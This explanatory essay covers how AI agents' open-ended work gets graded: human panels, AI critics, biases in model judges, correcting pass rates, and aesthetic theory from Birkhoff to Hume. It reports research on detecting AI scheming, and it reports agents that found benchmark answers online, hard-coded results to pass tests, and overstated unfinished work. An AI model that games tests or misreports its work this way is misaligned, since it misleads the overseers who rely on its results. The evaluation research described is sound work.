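A 2019 meta-analysis of comparative judgement by San Verhavert and colleagues found that each piece of work needs 10 to 14 comparisons to reach a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 to reach 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reaching 0.90 for 100 essays takes at least 1,300 comparisons, since each comparison covers two essays. Some systems save effort by choosing pairs that already seem close in quality, but the exam researcher Tom Bramley showed with simulations that this inflates the reliability figure.

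High reliability would not answer Sadler's question either, since judges could agree because they all like neat handwriting. JudgmentBench, a legal experiment, provides stronger evidence because the researchers knew the correct order of the work in advance. Comparisons recovered that order far better than rubrics did.

### Why judges disagree

Suppose several fundraisers grade an agent's appeal for a charity. One overlooks an incorrect donation total and gives the appeal a high mark. Two others notice everything but disagree about whether a sad story should come before the facts. Another two disagree because the agent's instructions didn't specify whether the appeal was for regular donors or strangers.

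Averaging across judges helps with careless errors like the first fundraiser's. If judges' mistakes are independent, the typical error of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of judges, so the average of nine judges has a third of the typical error of one. A second reading by the same person can also catch such mistakes.

The fundraisers who disagree about the sad story have different but legitimate standards. Averaging their scores estimates how fundraisers as a group would rate the appeal, which may be what the charity wants to know, but it doesn't show that either fundraiser was wrong. Averaging can also favour bland work. If half the judges give a bold appeal 9 and the other half give it 3, it averages 6 and loses to a dull appeal that everyone gives 7. This matters most where taste plays a large part. The Remote Labor Index tells evaluators to think like "a reasonable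 client", which is meant to give them all one standard.

In the last case, the goal is underspecified, and the judges are grading the appeal for different groups of donors. The average of their marks doesn't measure how well it works for either group. Someone has to ask the charity which donors it meant, or grade the appeal separately for each group.

Benchmarks avoid much of this last kind of disagreement by giving detailed instructions. Graders rated 89% of the GDPval tasks as well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5's work got worse because it struggled to work out what the tasks required. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not mean that AI could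 do a whole profession's work.

Written reasons help distinguish these cases. If the fundraisers read each other's comments, the one who missed the wrong total will probably change their mark. The two who disagree about the sad story will probably keep theirs, and the two who imagined different donors will discover the gap in the instructions.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Combining judges' verdicts does not correct mistakes they share. If each of three judges is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. But if a result looks better than it is, each judge might have only a 40% chance of judging it correctly. A majority vote of three would then be right about 35% of the time, and a larger panel would do even worse.

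Partial overlap in judges' errors also limits how much accuracy extra judges can add. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of judges is only about as accurate as three independent ones.

In the Remote Labor Index, one project called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. Judges who looked only at the picture would have been fooled, however many there were. An evaluator had to open the 3D model in the right software to see the problem.

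In a May 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Bowkis and colleagues argue that even careful experts are systematically wrong on some fuzzy tasks. Their main example is judging whether a new AI system is scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Researchers can't safely test for this directly, so they have to use proxies such as honesty tests, judge how relevant each result is, and combine the results into one risk estimate.

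The combining step can fail even if every study is sound. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a scheming system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But suppose all ten depend on the same theory of how AI systems work, the theory has a 5% chance of being false, and none of the studies would detect scheming if the theory were false. Then the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%, and someone who treated the studies as independent would be far too confident.

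Human researchers make errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those in AI-written research to be harder to find. AI agents can make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't know to look for them. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to the system being tested that it is in a test. Copies of one model share blind spots. They can also produce more research than people have time to read. Training agents on human approval could remove the errors that reviewers catch and leave mainly those they miss.

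Some of these claims are predictions. The paper cites examples of AI systems producing false proofs and overstating unfinished work, but it doesn't measure how often expert reviewers miss errors in AI research compared with human research. Leike replies that researchers have made much of this work measurable, which narrows the range of tasks affected.

The argument doesn't apply to all fuzzy tasks. Bowkis and colleagues say that people can give reliable feedback on writing, and that this feedback has helped models write well. A charity appeal is probably closer to this kind of task than to those the argument covers, at least when judges can check its facts.

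Another reply is that models might learn good judgement from tasks with checkable answers and apply it to tasks without them. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this could happen, but object that nobody could confirm it without a way to judge the harder tasks. They also consider splitting a hard judgement into parts, which can help if each part is easier to judge than the whole, even if experts still disagree about some parts. They regard this as unsolved too, because existing methods have no good way to combine the judgements of the parts when their errors are correlated.

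### Helping people to judge

Better aids might make human judges less prone to shared mistakes. Researchers can test an aid on work for which they already know the right verdict, for example because they planted the errors, and check whether judges with the aid come closer to that verdict than judges without it.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether critiques by an AI model help people find flaws in summaries of short texts. Other people had written some of the summaries to mislead. Participants who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who didn't. However, the researchers found signs that models could sometimes detect a flaw without describing it.

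In 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by Nat McAleese and colleagues, extended the method to code. The AI critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. Because a critique can make a judge more suspicious without making the judge more accurate, a trial has to count false alarms as well as real errors found.

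The form of the help also affects how much people trust it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. People relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. For the bathroom project, an aid that opened the 3D model next to the picture would probably be safer than one that gave a verdict.

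These trials used errors that someone could identify afterwards. They are therefore good evidence that critiques help people find flaws they overlooked, but weaker evidence about flaws that no expert would recognise even when a critique pointed them out. A critic may also miss the same flaws as the agent if both were trained on the same data.

### Hours and dollars

An expert took 109 minutes on average to grade a GDPval comparison for the first time, at an estimated cost of $86. A professional had taken 404 minutes to do the work. At that rate of grading, the 1,980 verdicts on one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000. Later gradings of the same task may go faster, but expert grading is still far too expensive for frequent tests during a model's development.

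Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index averaged 11.4 minutes per accept-or-reject verdict on projects that had taken freelancers an average of 28.9 hours. With three evaluators for each of the 240 projects, testing one agent takes about 137 hours of evaluator time.

Evaluators could be this quick partly because most of the work was bad. An evaluator who finds an empty file, or a video that lasts eight seconds when the client asked for eight minutes, can stop there. To accept a project, the evaluator has to check all of it and find no faults that matter. Human grading is therefore likely to become slower as agents improve, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest that it may also need more experienced evaluators.

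Delay also limits which projects people can grade. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that evaluators could judge only after waiting for results, such as improving a website's search ranking.

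## AI models as judges

GDPval's organisers put the cost of one expert comparison at $86. An AI model can read a report of 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) for at most five cents, based on the April 2026 prices for 21 models listed in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026). Model judges also answer quickly and many copies can work at once, so they easily meet Wei's conditions of speed and parallel checking, but accuracy is harder to achieve.

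### How a model judge reaches a verdict

Suppose a charity wants to grade 500 fundraising appeals that an agent wrote. For each appeal, a program assembles a prompt, the text that the judge receives. The prompt usually contains the agent's original instructions, the appeal, the criteria and the format for the verdict, such as a few sentences of reasoning followed by "pass" or "fail". The program then extracts the verdict from the judge's answer and adds up the results.

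Depending on the criteria, an AI judge can give one overall verdict, score each of several qualities, or answer narrow yes-or-no questions. Anthropic recommends grading each quality in a separate model call and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information, so that it doesn't invent a verdict.

The prompt may also include a reference answer. For the appeals, this could be a sheet with the correct donation totals. The judge then only has to compare the appeal's figures with the sheet, which is easier than working out whether they are right. But if the reference is a complete example appeal, the judge may mark down a good appeal that takes a different approach.

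A model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. A setting called temperature controls how random it is. Norman and colleagues cite studies in which repeated verdicts matched more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Taking the majority of several verdicts reduces this variation. Having a panel of different models vote can also cancel some errors peculiar to one model.

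### How often judges agree with people

Model judges became popular after a 2023 study by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, who introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, picked the same answer as human judges more than 80% of the time when neither called a tie. People agreed with each other about as often.

In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 newer judges on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons and two other benchmarks. On MT-Bench the scores have hardly moved. GPT-4o, from 2024, agreed with the human experts 83.2% of the time, and GPT-5.4, from 2026, 83.6%. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, the newer models did far better:

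| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench agreement | JudgeBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 83.2% | 0.45 | 66.7% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 83.6% | 0.46 | 81.2% | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% | 0.88 |

The likely reason is that MT-Bench records preferences, on which people themselves disagree, so even a perfect judge could not get close to 100%.

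Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, although Norman and colleagues attribute the low kappas to it. If two verdicts are equally common, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70, well above 0.49. The agreement figures exclude comparisons that the human called a tie, while the kappas apparently include them, so much of the gap probably comes from ties that the judges failed to recognise.

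AI judges agree with experts less often on professional work, as with GDPval's automated grader. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which judges agreed with experts about two-thirds of the time on tasks that need specialist knowledge. Experts often disagree with one another on such work too, so these figures don't show how many of the judges' verdicts were wrong.

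### The order of presentation

An AI judge comparing two appeals should pick the same one whichever it reads first. Researchers test this by showing the judge each pair in both orders and counting how often its pick changes. A judge that guessed at random would change its pick half the time.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested judges from four older families of open-weight models. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict for 55.4% of pairs, and for 78.8% with Google's Gemma 2. Random guessing would change about half of the verdicts, so it can't explain these rates. The judges often picked the answer in a particular position, usually the first, regardless of its content.

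Many newer judges show less position bias on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues measured this bias as the difference between the first answer's share of wins and 50%. It was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model. Qwen was also the most consistent judge when it saw the same comparisons again, with a reliability of 0.992, so repeating a comparison doesn't expose the bias.

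A judge that shows little order bias on one task may show more on another. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges chose between the original design of a machine-learning study and a version with a planted flaw. Opus 4.6, almost unbiased on MT-Bench, showed one of the clearest order effects here. When it chose correctly in only one of the two orders, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time. It could find these flaws, but whether it did depended on the order. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 4.1 points on MT-Bench, yet *BayesJudge* (2026) found that it strongly favoured whichever of two summaries came second.

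Judges seem to be more sensitive to order when the options are close in quality. Zarei and colleagues had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, all cut to similar lengths. When the judges had to name a winner, reversing the order changed 24% to 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. They mostly favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first summary if the article came before both and the second if it came after. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't tell which summary is better. The inconsistency fell by 44% to 65% when judges were allowed to answer "equal" and were asked to reflect on each criterion before giving a verdict.

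More reasoning might help further. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, showed almost no order effects. But it tested them on multiple-choice questions and questions about sets of documents, not on judging. Norman and colleagues switched this reasoning off, so their figures may overstate the bias of such models in normal use.

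The usual remedy is to ask the judge in both orders and record a tie if its verdicts differ. This doubles the number of judgments and, as Awuni and colleagues point out, discards any slight but genuine preference the judge had.

### Length

In the first drafts that Zarei and colleagues collected, the longer summary won 74% of comparisons that had a winner, although it was only about 13 words longer on average. A longer summary may cover more of the article, so this doesn't prove a bias toward length. The researchers then set a word limit for each article, and a program counted the words in each summary and sent it back for revision until it was close to the limit. This reduced the average difference to about one word, and the longer summary then won 57% of the time.

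Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias on MT-Bench. The correlation between an answer's extra length and whether it won was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, compared with about 0.25 for the first drafts of the summaries. Newer judges can't fully explain the difference, because both studies used GPT-4o-mini. Length bias may have become small for chatbot answers, but anyone using AI judges to grade reports or appeals would still need to measure it.

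### A model's own style

Judges also tend to favour text by models from their own family (related models from the same developer). This bias is hard to measure because some families do write better answers. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, the Qwen judge appeared very biased towards Qwen, but the other judges also favoured Qwen's answers. The researchers therefore compared each judge's support for its own family's answers with the other three judges' support for the same answers. Every family got more support from its own judge, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points.

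Familiarity may explain much of this. On average, each token of a same-family answer was about twice as predictable to the judge as a token of another family's answer. When the researchers accounted for predictability, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%.

Clear criteria reduce AI judges' bias toward their own answers but don't remove it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used requirements that a program can check, such as "no commas", to find out when judges were wrong. When an answer failed a requirement, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it themselves. On HealthBench, the bias changed models' scores by up to 10 points. It was stronger for criteria about communication or referring people to emergency care than for those about accuracy. A majority vote of five judges from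 different model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

In the most extreme case, GPT-5 judged whether code would pass particular tests. It was right 97% of the time, but was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. It may have favoured its own style, but a model that misunderstands a problem when writing code could also easily misunderstand it again when judging that code.

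### Work the judge could not do itself

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a way to test whether a judge supports its own bad answers out of favouritism or because it has difficulty with the question. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's, and replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model. If the judge supports both bad answers equally, the cause is difficulty with the question.

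On one set of general requests, Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own inferior answers an average 37.6% chance of being better, only 4.9 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. For Gemma 2 9B the difference was 22.9 points, so some favouritism remained. When Roytburg and colleagues re-examined earlier findings using this comparison, about half were no longer statistically significant.

A judge's difficulty with a question affects its verdicts on every agent's work, so for users it is at least as serious as favouritism. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) also found that judges wrongly favoured their own answers mainly on tasks they did badly. Reasoning at length before giving a verdict reduced this error in that study, but Pombal and colleagues saw no such benefit when judges checked whether answers followed simple instructions.

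The JudgeBench results suggest that this weakness has shrunk considerably for short questions with known answers. They are less reassuring about an agent's week-long project, which may also be too hard for the judge. A reference answer can help, but many open-ended goals don't have one.

### Correcting the pass rate

If evaluators know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct its overall results. Let q be the true share of results that are good. The true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of good results that the judge passes. The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of bad results that it passes. Then

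observed pass rate = TPR × q + FPR × (1 − q)

Suppose the judge passes 90% of good appeals and 20% of bad ones, and that it passes 62% of the agent's appeals. Solving for q gives

q = (observed pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) = (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.60

Sixty percent of the appeals are good, and the judge passes 62% of all appeals. Good appeals account for 54 of those 62 percentage points and bad ones for 8, so the bad appeals it passes nearly offset the good ones it rejects. If only 10% of the appeals were good, the same judge would pass 27% of all appeals.

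Since 1978, epidemiologists have used the Rogan–Gladen estimator to correct for a test's errors when estimating how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to model judges. Experts label a sample of results as good or bad, and the evaluator counts how many of each the judge passes.

If experts label 100 good and 100 bad appeals to estimate TPR and FPR, the uncertainty in those two rates alone makes the corrected figure of 60% uncertain by about 7 points either way. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so it magnifies errors much more as the judge gets worse. For a judge that passes 60% of good work and 50% of bad work, the difference is 0.10, so a one-point error in the observed pass rate becomes a ten-point error in q.

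### When the judge is easier on one agent

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good results it passes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad results it passes. If both rates are the same for two agents and the TPR is higher than the FPR, the agent with the larger share of good results will also have the higher expected pass rate. The expected pass rates therefore rank the agents correctly, even though they misstate how often each agent succeeds. The ranking can be wrong if one agent's bad work is more convincing, because the judge then has a higher FPR for that agent.

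| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly good results | 60% | 50% |
| Good results that the judge passes | 90% | 90% |
| Bad results that the judge passes | 20% | 40% |
| Observed pass rate | 62% | 65% |
| "Corrected" with agent A's error rates | 60% | 64% |

Agent B is 10 points worse than agent A but appears 3 points better, perhaps because it writes confident summaries of work it didn't finish. Correcting both scores with error rates measured on agent A slightly increases this false lead. Grading more results would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

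Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on difficult biology questions and found a real case where a comparison corrected with shared error rates confidently ranked the less accurate model higher. For one judge, Mistral Large, the difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate was 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 12B, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

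The solution is to have experts label some of each agent's work. Fiedler's simulations favour a method called PPI++, which starts from the experts' pass rate on the labelled sample. It then adjusts that rate using the difference between the judge's pass rates on the agent's remaining work and on the sample. A poor judge makes this estimate less precise but is much less likely to reverse the agents' ranking.

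### Agreement with the average person

TPR and FPR only apply if each result is either good or bad, but people reasonably disagree about the results of many open-ended requests. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) studied such requests, such as writing a metaphor about time or a motto for a social media page. In the study, 25 people rated each of 750 responses, and 25 people compared each of 500 pairs. Earlier datasets typically had about three opinions per item, too few to show whether people were divided.

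The researchers then correlated the average human rating with scores from language models, reward models and model judges, including GPT-4o. The correlations were substantially lower for responses that people disagreed about most, and for responses of similar average quality.

A high overall agreement rate can hide a judge's poor performance on the pairs where people disagree. For example, 100 pairs of charity appeals might include 90 with an obvious winner and 10 on which donors are split. A judge that is right about 95% of the obvious pairs and guesses on the rest will match the majority about 90% of the time, even though it does no better than chance on the 10 pairs where taste matters. We would learn little about those pairs even if the judge matched the majority on all of them, because a majority can be slim. If 13 of 25 donors prefer the first appeal, a judge that picks it still disagrees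 with 12 of them.

However, some of the fall in correlation is a statistical effect. When responses have nearly the same average rating, the remaining differences are largely noise, and even an ideal judge's scores would correlate poorly with them. The study is therefore better evidence that judges' scores are uninformative in such cases than that judges are poor at assessing quality. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the study's better-known claim that different models give strikingly similar answers, but they didn't test its findings about judges.

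### Judges that use the product or read the run

So far the judge has only read a finished text, which isn't enough to evaluate an app like the one in Apple's App Store whose sound switch did nothing. The switch may look fine in a picture, so the judge has to press it. According to Anthropic, the team behind Bolt, an AI tool for building apps, tests its agent's apps with agents that operate a web browser. Such a judge can find faults that a reader would miss, but it can also overlook a button or screen and then wrongly blame or credit the app.

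A judge can also read the log, the record of everything an agent did during a run. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard of Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) collected logs from 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, too many for people to read. The researchers analysed some of these logs with Docent, a tool in which language models search for behaviour that a person has described. Their main analysis covered 1,634 logs from three benchmarks.

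The logs showed things that the scores had missed:

- On a test of web research, agents found the benchmark's own answers online in eight cases. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.
- Some agents took actions that would be serious in real use, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. A benchmark gives that the same zero as declining to answer.
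- In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, so the failure may not have been its own fault.
- One ready-made agent for a customer-service benchmark had examples from the test itself in its instructions. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results.

The researchers checked Docent by reading a sample of the logs it had flagged. This measures how many of its reports are false alarms, but not how many problems it missed. To estimate that, someone has to read logs that Docent did not flag. If a person reads 100 of these at random and finds no problem, the true rate of missed problems among unflagged logs could still be as high as 3%. Docent also looks only for the behaviour that people describe to it, so it could miss a new kind of shortcut.

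Reading logs can also expose a bad grader. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. An Anthropic researcher then found faults in the benchmark, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after these problems were fixed and the agent was given a less restrictive setup.

### Checking a judge before relying on it

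A judge's performance on public benchmarks is a weak guide to its performance on a new task. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The evaluator therefore needs expert labels on real work from the task at hand, covering every agent in the comparison. The sample should include plenty of bad work, especially bad work that looks good, because a handful of failures is too few to estimate FPR usefully. At GDPval's price of $86 per verdict, labelling 200 of the 500 charity appeals would cost about $17,000, compared with $43,000 for having experts grade them all.

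At least two experts should label part of the sample independently. If they agree with each other only 70% of the time, nobody should expect the judge to agree with them 90% of the time. The judge should be scored separately on the results where the experts disagree, since the overall agreement rate can hide failures there.

The evaluator can then calculate TPR, FPR and kappa for each agent and run some tests that need no further labels. Norman and colleagues recommend swapping the order of each pair and repeating every judgement at least three times. They warn against trusting a very consistent judge until the order test has shown that its bias is small. The evaluator can also add a paragraph of padding to some results to see whether their scores rise, and repeat the evaluation with a judge from another model family. If the ranking changes with the judge, experts should decide between the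 agents whose positions changed.

This check doesn't stay valid indefinitely, because companies sometimes update the judge's model without changing its name, and a new agent may make mistakes that the old ones didn't. An evaluator who keeps the labelled sample can rerun the judge on it after an update, but a new agent needs fresh labels.

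## Why aesthetic criteria resist automatic checking

The designers of the waterfall task had no formula for a pleasing picture. In 1933 the American mathematician George David Birkhoff had published one for beauty in general, in a book called *Aesthetic Measure*. Birkhoff thought that perceiving an object takes effort, which grows with the object's complexity C, and that noticing order O in it, such as symmetry, rewards the effort. The object's beauty M is then the ratio of the two:

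M = O / C

### Scoring a square

Order and complexity mean different things for a vase and a melody, so Birkhoff defined them separately for each class of object. *Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure* (Douchová, 2015) explains the definitions for polygons. Complexity, C, is the number of straight lines on which the sides lie. A six-pointed star has twelve sides, but they lie on six lines, so its C is 6. Order is O = V + E + R + HV − F. The table shows the calculation for a square standing on one side and a regular star standing on one point.

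| Term | Square | Six-pointed star |
|---|---|---|
| V: left and right halves mirror each other | 1 | 1 |
| E: the shape looks balanced | 1 | 1 |
| R: half the number of turns that bring it back to the start, up to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| HV: fit with a grid of horizontal and vertical lines | 2 | 1 |
| F: deduction for faults, such as very narrow angles | 0 | 0 |
| Order O | 6 | 6 |
| Complexity C | 4 | 6 |
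| Beauty M = O / C | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The two shapes have the same order, and the square scores higher only because it has fewer lines. Tilting the square onto a corner lowers HV to 1 and the square's score to 1.25.

No polygon scores higher than the upright square. O is never more than 7, so a shape with five or more lines scores at most 7/5 = 1.4. The best triangle scores 7/6, and every other four-sided shape scores 1.25 or less. Birkhoff noted this result and added that such mathematics "becomes a mere game if carried too far."

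Birkhoff never tested the formula experimentally, according to Studio International (1972). Within a few years, psychologists began to do so by asking volunteers which shapes they liked, and Douchová reports that the volunteers' preferences did not correlate with the formula's scores. One reason may be that the formula has no term for the length of a shape's outline. In *Aesthetic Preference for Polygon Shape*, Friedenberg and Bertamini (2015) had people rate eight-sided shapes of roughly equal area, and they rated the shapes with longer outlines as more attractive.

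A defender of Birkhoff can reply that these tests measured the wrong thing. Someone may like the star more and still judge the square to be better formed, and Birkhoff wanted to measure form alone, without personal associations. This reply weakens the case against the formula but isn't evidence for it.

The formula failed even though people share some aesthetic preferences. *Cultural Relativity in Aesthetic Judgments* (1971) reports that when 179 British students and 115 Japanese students rated polygons and other designs, the two countries' average ratings correlated highly. Averages hide a lot of individual disagreement, but the two groups clearly shared some pattern of preference that a formula could have captured.

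Birkhoff's own applications show how much the formula leaves out. Science News' *A Measure of Beauty* describes a version for poetry that counts rhymes, alliteration and musical sounds. A verse by Tennyson scored 0.77, and a poem that Birkhoff wrote to suit the formula scored 0.62. The score doesn't include meaning, although Birkhoff agreed that a poem needs a poetic idea. Similarly, the formula rates the square as the most beautiful polygon, but Birkhoff advised against it for cinema screens because a frame shouldn't draw attention to itself.

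### Sibley's argument

Perhaps Birkhoff just picked the wrong terms. The British philosopher Frank Sibley gave a reason to expect every formula of this kind to fail. Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, starts from two kinds of remark about art. Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a painting uses pale blues and has kneeling figures in the foreground. Seeing that it is serene, or that it lacks balance, takes taste, by which Sibley means an ability to notice things and not a personal liking. The argument then runs as follows:

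1. Aesthetic qualities depend on ordinary features. A vase is delicate because of its colour and its curves.
2. No set of ordinary features guarantees an aesthetic quality. However fully someone describes a vase in ordinary terms, a person who hasn't seen it can still wonder whether it is delicate.
3. A checklist of ordinary features therefore can't certify that something is delicate, graceful or moving.

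Sibley spends most of the argument defending the second premise, by comparing aesthetic words with other words that lack strict definitions. Nobody can list exactly what makes a person intelligent. But playing chess well can only count in favour, and if a person has enough abilities of this sort, nobody can deny that they are intelligent. Similarly, an offer and an acceptance make a contract unless something such as fraud or duress cancels it, so once we know that nothing has, we can conclude that there is a contract.

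The same feature can support different aesthetic judgments. Pale colours, slimness and gentle curves are as typical of insipid things as of delicate ones. A regular metre can make one poem powerful and another monotonous. A patch of colour that makes one picture delicate can ruin another.

*Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) argues that a rubric that adds up weighted points misses how qualities interact in creative work, whatever the weights, and reports that the project's own scoring scheme, an elaborate tree of sub-qualities, failed for this reason. For example, suppose pale colours improve pictures with soft lines and spoil pictures with hard ones. A rubric that gives points for pale colours is wrong about the hard-lined pictures, and one that deducts points is wrong about the soft-lined ones.

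The rubric's writer could add an item for the combination of pale colours and soft lines, but there are far too many combinations to list them all, as there are with conflicts between the parts of a result.

Sibley argues that even if we had a name for every shade and curve, we couldn't state the conditions for being delicate, so the difficulty isn't only complexity. The quality depends on the exact combination of features in a particular work, and a slight change might destroy it. This seems right about rules that a person could write down. But if aesthetic qualities depend on ordinary features, two pictures that match in every detail, seen in the same setting, should be equally delicate. So there is some relation between the details and the quality, and a machine might learn part of it from examples even if nobody can state it.

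### What a checker can still rule out

Ordinary features can't establish that a work has a given aesthetic quality, but Sibley concedes that they can rule some qualities out. If a painting consists only of a few very pale bars on a pale background, we know without seeing it that it can't be garish or fiery.

An automatic checker can therefore reject work only in clear cases. If a client asks for a fiery poster, a program can safely reject one that is pale grey all over, but not one that is 90% pale grey, because a single red figure might make the whole poster fiery. Sibley notes that paleness usually counts against garishness, but only a picture that is pale all over is certain not to be garish. A program that rejects work just for being untypical will throw out good work that achieves its effect in an unusual way.

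Sibley also allows for cases where an ordinary description seems to settle an aesthetic judgment. With some kinds of glassware, the thinner the glass, the more delicate it is, and a description of a face with one rheumy eye, a warty nose and a greenish pallor may be enough to call it hideous. Sibley regards these cases as rare.

In practical design work, results fail far more often for reasons unrelated to taste than for poor taste. *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026) tests AI systems on whole sets of designs for a client and evaluates taste separately from other requirements. An AI judge checks that the system delivered every file and got the facts right. If a name has to appear on three posters and is misspelled on one, the system fails that requirement. Professional designers make the final choice. They compare sets made for the same brief, without knowing which system made them,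 and pick the one they would give the client.

*DesignTaste* (2026) compares AI designs with award-winning ones, using criteria that draw on those of design prizes such as Red Dot. Its scoring has a similar asymmetry. A poster can express its theme in many ways and still score well, but it loses marks if it clearly conflicts with its subject or purpose.

### General criteria and good guesses

The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley thought that criticism does have general standards. He held that critics' reasons for praising a work come down to unity, complexity and intensity, and that each of these qualities always counts in a work's favour. (Birkhoff's formula, by contrast, divides by complexity.) In Beardsley's view, a regular metre helps a poem when it makes the poem more unified or intense and harms it when it makes the poem less so.

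Beardsley may be right about this and still give a program nothing to check, because it takes taste to see whether a poem is unified. "Unified" is the first word on Sibley's list of aesthetic terms. In *Aesthetic and Non‐Aesthetic*, Sibley (2001) also separates overall verdicts from judgements such as "delicate" or "unified". His argument concerns the step from ordinary features to aesthetic qualities, while Beardsley's criteria concern the step from those qualities to a verdict. Someone who accepts both can still put "the poem is unified" in a rubric, as long as the judge applying it can tell whether it is.

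A stronger objection is that a checker doesn't need a guarantee. Sibley imagines a person without taste who studies many examples and works out some generalisations. He admits that this person might often say the right thing, but insists that they would only be guessing, and that a slight change in the object could make their generalisations fail at any time.

A model trained on people's verdicts is in much the same position, except that it has far more examples and doesn't have to put its generalisations into words. An evaluator cares less about whether the model has taste than about how often it is right, which Sibley's argument doesn't settle. The argument does give a reason to test the model on work unlike its training examples, because guesses of this kind should go wrong there.

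The American philosopher Arnold Isenberg had raised a related doubt about the reasons critics give. A critic might praise the wavelike outline of a group of figures in a painting by El Greco. The outline is there, but nobody thinks a painting is better just for having a wavy line. Isenberg concluded that the critic is showing us where to look, rather than offering evidence from which the verdict follows. If the remark works, we see what the critic saw.

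If a model judge praises a story for its short final sentence, a program can confirm that the sentence is short, but this doesn't confirm that the ending works. A person has to reread the ending with the judge's remark in mind to decide that.

### Whose taste a predictor predicts

A model trained on people's aesthetic verdicts depends on whose verdicts it learns from. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that some people's verdicts count for more than others'. For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of true judges, who have good sense, fine perception, long practice, wide experience for comparison and no prejudice. To illustrate, he retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a barrel of wine. One finds it good apart from a hint of leather, and the other detects iron. People laugh at both until someone empties the barrel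 and finds an old key on a leather strap at the bottom.

The key in Hume's wine story shows that fine perception can be tested. An evaluator could similarly make a small change to a poem's rhythm and see which judges notice. But the key proves only that the men could taste leather and iron, not that the wine was good. Hume also accepted that good judges will sometimes differ without either being at fault, as when a young reader prefers Ovid's love poetry and an older one prefers the historian Tacitus.

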